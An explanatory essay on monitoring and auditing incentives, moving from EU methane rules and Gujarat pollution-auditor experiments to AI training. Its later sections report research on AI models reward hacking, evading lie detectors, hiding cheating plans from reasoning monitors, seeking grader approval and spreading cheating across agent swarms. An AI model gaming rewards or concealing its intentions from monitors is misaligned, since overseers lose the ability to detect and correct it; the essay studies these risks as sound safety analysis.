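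The European Union has nearly finalized a two-year delay to its methane rules for imported fossil fuels. Its 2024 methane regulation would have required importers of oil, gas and coal to show from January 2027 that producers monitor and report their methane. The European Commission proposed a one-year delay, the European Parliament voted for three, and Parliament and the member states settled on two on 19 November 2026. Under the deal, the monitoring duties start in January 2029, and companies must report methane emitted per unit of energy from August 2030 instead of August 2028, The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports. Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). It still needed formal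 endorsement, which negotiators expected before the end of the year.

The official reason for the delay is security of supply. Energy prices had risen because of the conflict in the Middle East, and importers warned they might not find enough fuel that met the rules. The member states also wanted to give companies and exporting countries more time to prepare. Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) adds that the fossil fuel industry had pressed for the delay. Colman and colleagues report that the Commission had said the rules posed no risk to affordability or energy security. They quote Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the European Parliament, who said independent studies had found enough compliant gas on the market to supply the EU twice over.

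Neither government's stated case depends on doubts about what satellites can detect. As Spark Climate Solutions points out in *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*, the measurements will continue without the American programme, but the federal government will no longer act on them.

### When falsifying is the cheaper offence

Even a rule that imposes penalties can encourage false reports if it sets them badly. Karplus and colleagues note that Chinese plants historically faced lower penalties for falsifying data than for exceeding the emission limit, and that the early rules had no schedule of penalties for breaking reporting requirements.

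Suppose a plant can't meet the limit this year, and the fine is 100,000 yuan for exceeding it and 50,000 for a false report. If the regulator fines a plant that lies only for the lie, lying is cheaper than telling the truth even when a satellite exposes every false report, so a better satellite would not help.

A plant caught lying pays 150,000 yuan if the regulator charges it with both offences. Lying then saves money on average only if the chance of detection is below two-thirds (100,000 ÷ 150,000). If the fine for falsification were 900,000 yuan, the total would be a million and the threshold would fall to 10%. A large enough penalty can therefore deter lying even when the check is weak.

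The drawback is that weak checks flag many honest plants. In the earlier example of 1,000 plants, only 37% of the plants flagged by a fairly accurate satellite check were cheating, so a regulator who fined every flagged plant a million yuan would mostly punish honest ones. It makes more sense to use satellite readings to choose which plants to inspect, and to base fines on what the inspectors find. China has since introduced criminal penalties for forging data, and the convictions in Tangshan show that courts use them.

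### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Someone also has to choose and pay the independent verifiers who check companies' reports. The EU's review of its methane rules, due by January 2028, will consider whether there are enough of these verifiers. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that verifiers' incentives matter at least as much as their number.

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors who reported violations risked losing clients to more lenient competitors.

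Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, and the factory paid nothing.
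- Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put them to pass a factory without attracting attention.

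Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also emitted less air and water pollution than factories under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them.

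The new system introduced its parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment, central payment and re-checks may all be necessary, or one of them may account for most of the effect. China's outsourcing of its air monitoring also used central payment, but it let the monitoring firms sell other services to the cities, and the readings became less trustworthy after such sales.

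In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to the regulator, while the second measurement, a re-check, affected the auditor's pay. The re-check had no direct consequences for the factory, which had the strongest reason to corrupt it. A factory that wanted to look clean would have had to influence both the auditor and an engineer who might not turn up.

### Fixed and random audits

An audit deters cheating only if the measured party can't predict its timing. American local governments knew the EPA's monitoring dates in advance, and the air was cleaner on those days.

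Suppose a plant saves $10,000 each day it switches off its pollution controls. The regulator can visit on one day in six. A visit on a day when the controls are off detects the violation 80% of the time, and a detected violation leads to a $90,000 fine. The table shows the plant's results over six days, in thousands of dollars.

| Audit schedule | What the plant does | Savings | Expected fine | Net gain |
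|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day, announced | Cheats on the other five days | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| Each day with a chance of one in six | Cheats every day | 60 | 6 × 1/6 × 0.8 × 90 = 72 | −12 |
| Each day with a chance of one in six | Never cheats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator makes the same number of visits on average under both schedules, but only the random one deters the plant from cheating. Raising the fine wouldn't improve the announced schedule, because the plant never pays it. Random visits deter cheating only if the fine exceeds 75. With a fine of 60, a plant that cheats every day saves 60 and expects to pay only 48 in fines.

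Random visits are not always the best use of inspectors, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra ones randomly. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because inspectors already had a good idea which factories were the worst. A sensible regulator might send most inspectors where it suspects trouble and keep some random visits to catch factories that have learned to appear clean.

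The calculation doesn't transfer easily to AI training. A factory manager can read the rules and decide not to cheat before paying a single fine. Reinforcement learning mostly changes a model through the scores it actually receives. If engineers audit a random sixth of the model's answers and subtract points for each cheat they find, the average score for a given way of cheating is:

average score = score without audits − audit rate × chance of detection × penalty

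Penalising a model during training for what random audits find makes the audit result part of the reward. The effect is much the same as checking every answer and applying a smaller penalty, but with more noise. If the model can't predict which answers will be audited, random timing can keep it from behaving well on those alone. But audits catch some kinds of cheating more often than others, and training will favour any kind they can't detect.

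### The case for training on every good signal

Some information is too useful to leave out of training. Holmstrom's result about employment contracts suggests this, since even a noisy signal can improve incentives. If engineers know that a coding model is cheating on its tests but leave this out of the reward, training will keep rewarding the cheating.

Using a second measurement in the reward can help a lot. When Alibaba's engineers added a monitor of their coding model's actions to its reward, the flagged shortcuts nearly disappeared, and the model passed more tasks without them. If the engineers had used the monitor only for audits, they would have known about the shortcuts but needed another way to stop them.

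Training against a detector can also make models honest under some conditions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label the answers that language models learned from. With one reinforcement-learning method, the models could learn to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A different method, which trained models on a fixed set of answers and so gave them less chance to discover evasions, kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracy.

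So the argument for adding a signal to the reward is strongest when the signal misses little and the model has few chances to explore what it misses. The argument is weaker for a detector that catches most cheats of known kinds but has never faced a model that trained against it. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector was of this kind, and it became much less reliable once an agent trained against it.

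### What engineers lose by training on a detector

Suppose a model cheats on 11% of its tasks. On 10% of tasks it uses a method that a monitor can detect, and on 1% it uses one that the monitor can't. Both methods earn a higher score than honest work. As long as the monitor isn't part of the reward, the engineers see ten-elevenths of the cheating and know they have a problem.

The engineers then add the monitor to the reward. The detectable method disappears, and cheating falls to 1%. This is a big improvement, but the monitor now detects nothing, and the remaining method still earns a higher reward than honest work. If training continues long enough, that method could spread to 20% of tasks, almost twice the original rate of cheating, while the monitor that first revealed the cheating still detects none.

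Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed something similar at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and this reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat on a coding task. A second model that monitored the reasoning caught 95% of the cheats the researchers had identified, compared with 60% for one that monitored only the actions. The researchers then trained the first model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Light training helped, but with heavier training the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it, so the monitor missed most of the cheating.

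This differs from the Alibaba result in what the monitor read. Alibaba's monitor read commands and file edits, and a model has to issue a command to look up a published fix. But a model can leave an intention out of its written reasoning and still act on it. Engineers have more to gain by keeping the monitor out of the reward when a model can remove the evidence and still cheat.

Some evidence also suggests that training on rewards can change what a model tries to do in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. The run included no safety training, so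 the result doesn't measure how released models behave, and a single run of one model can't show how common the effect is. But the experiment directly tests whether a model's general aims have changed. Ordinary reward-hacking examples leave that question open, because a model that exploits a faulty test may have learned only that one trick.

If a model does work out what its grader wants, adding another signal to the grader may not help much, because the model will try to satisfy the new signal too. This is harmless when the signal rewards good work and harmful when the signal has a flaw. A check that never enters the reward gives the model no such experience to learn from. (It could still learn about the check from documents in its training data, so engineers may want to keep the details out of them.)

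Varied training may not prevent this. A trick that exploits one faulty test is useless on the others, but seeking reward is a strategy that works across many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four AI organisations, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays the same, more varied training favours such general strategies.

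Suppose engineers have enough computing power for 1,000 training tasks. If all the tasks come from one environment, a model can earn reward 1,000 times with a trick that works only there. If each task comes from a different environment, the model can earn reward only once with each such trick, but it can still earn reward every time by finding out what the scorer checks and doing that.

The prediction comes from a model of training, and experiments are still needed to show how strong the effect is. Being helpful and solving the task properly are also general strategies, so varied training could favour them too. The prediction is also about varied environments, while several reward signals can apply within one environment. Still, it gives engineers a reason not to treat varied training as a substitute for a check that training never uses.

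### How to use a held-back check

A held-back check has to lead to some action, or it will be another unanswered alert. The simplest action is to reject the finished model and train another. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that rejecting models this way puts far less pressure on the check than using it as a reward.

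Suppose 20 of every 100 training runs produce a cheating model, and an audit catches 90% of the cheating models and clears all the honest ones. Two cheating models and 80 honest models pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being a cheat (2 ÷ 82). Engineers can repeatedly reject failures and start new runs without changing this figure, as long as the runs are independent and nobody uses the audit results to adjust the training.

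If 90 of every 100 runs produce a cheat, nine cheats pass along with ten honest models, so a passing model has a 47% chance of being a cheat. Engineers don't know the true rate of cheating in advance, but a long series of failures suggests it is high. If nine models in a row fail, a pass by the tenth should reassure engineers much less, and they should look for the cause of the failures.

Looking for the cause of an audit failure makes the audit less independent of the training. If engineers read the failures, change the reward, and audit again, they carry some information about the audit into the next run. After enough rounds, they may have selected a training method that produces models in which the audit finds no faults. The audit loses its independence much more slowly this way than if its score were used directly in training, because each run gives the engineers only a few facts instead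 of millions of scores. They can slow the loss further by keeping a second audit that they rarely use.

The held-back check also needs to make different errors from the reward. Strong AI judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an engineer who trains on one and audits with another could miss much of what went wrong. A stronger judge may not help either if it uses the same rubric as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model would have looked like a success if such a judge had been the only audit.

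Rejecting individual cheats may not be enough when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

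These agents picked up cheating from what they saw during their work, so the result doesn't depend on a reward that favours cheating. This is a problem for occasional audits, because a cheat that one agent gets away with can spread to its teammates before the next check. Even an audit that finds and rejects the first cheat may come too late if the other agents have already seen it. Engineers could try removing the attempt from the shared record or restarting the agents that saw it, though Vaid's results on rejection don't show whether either would work.
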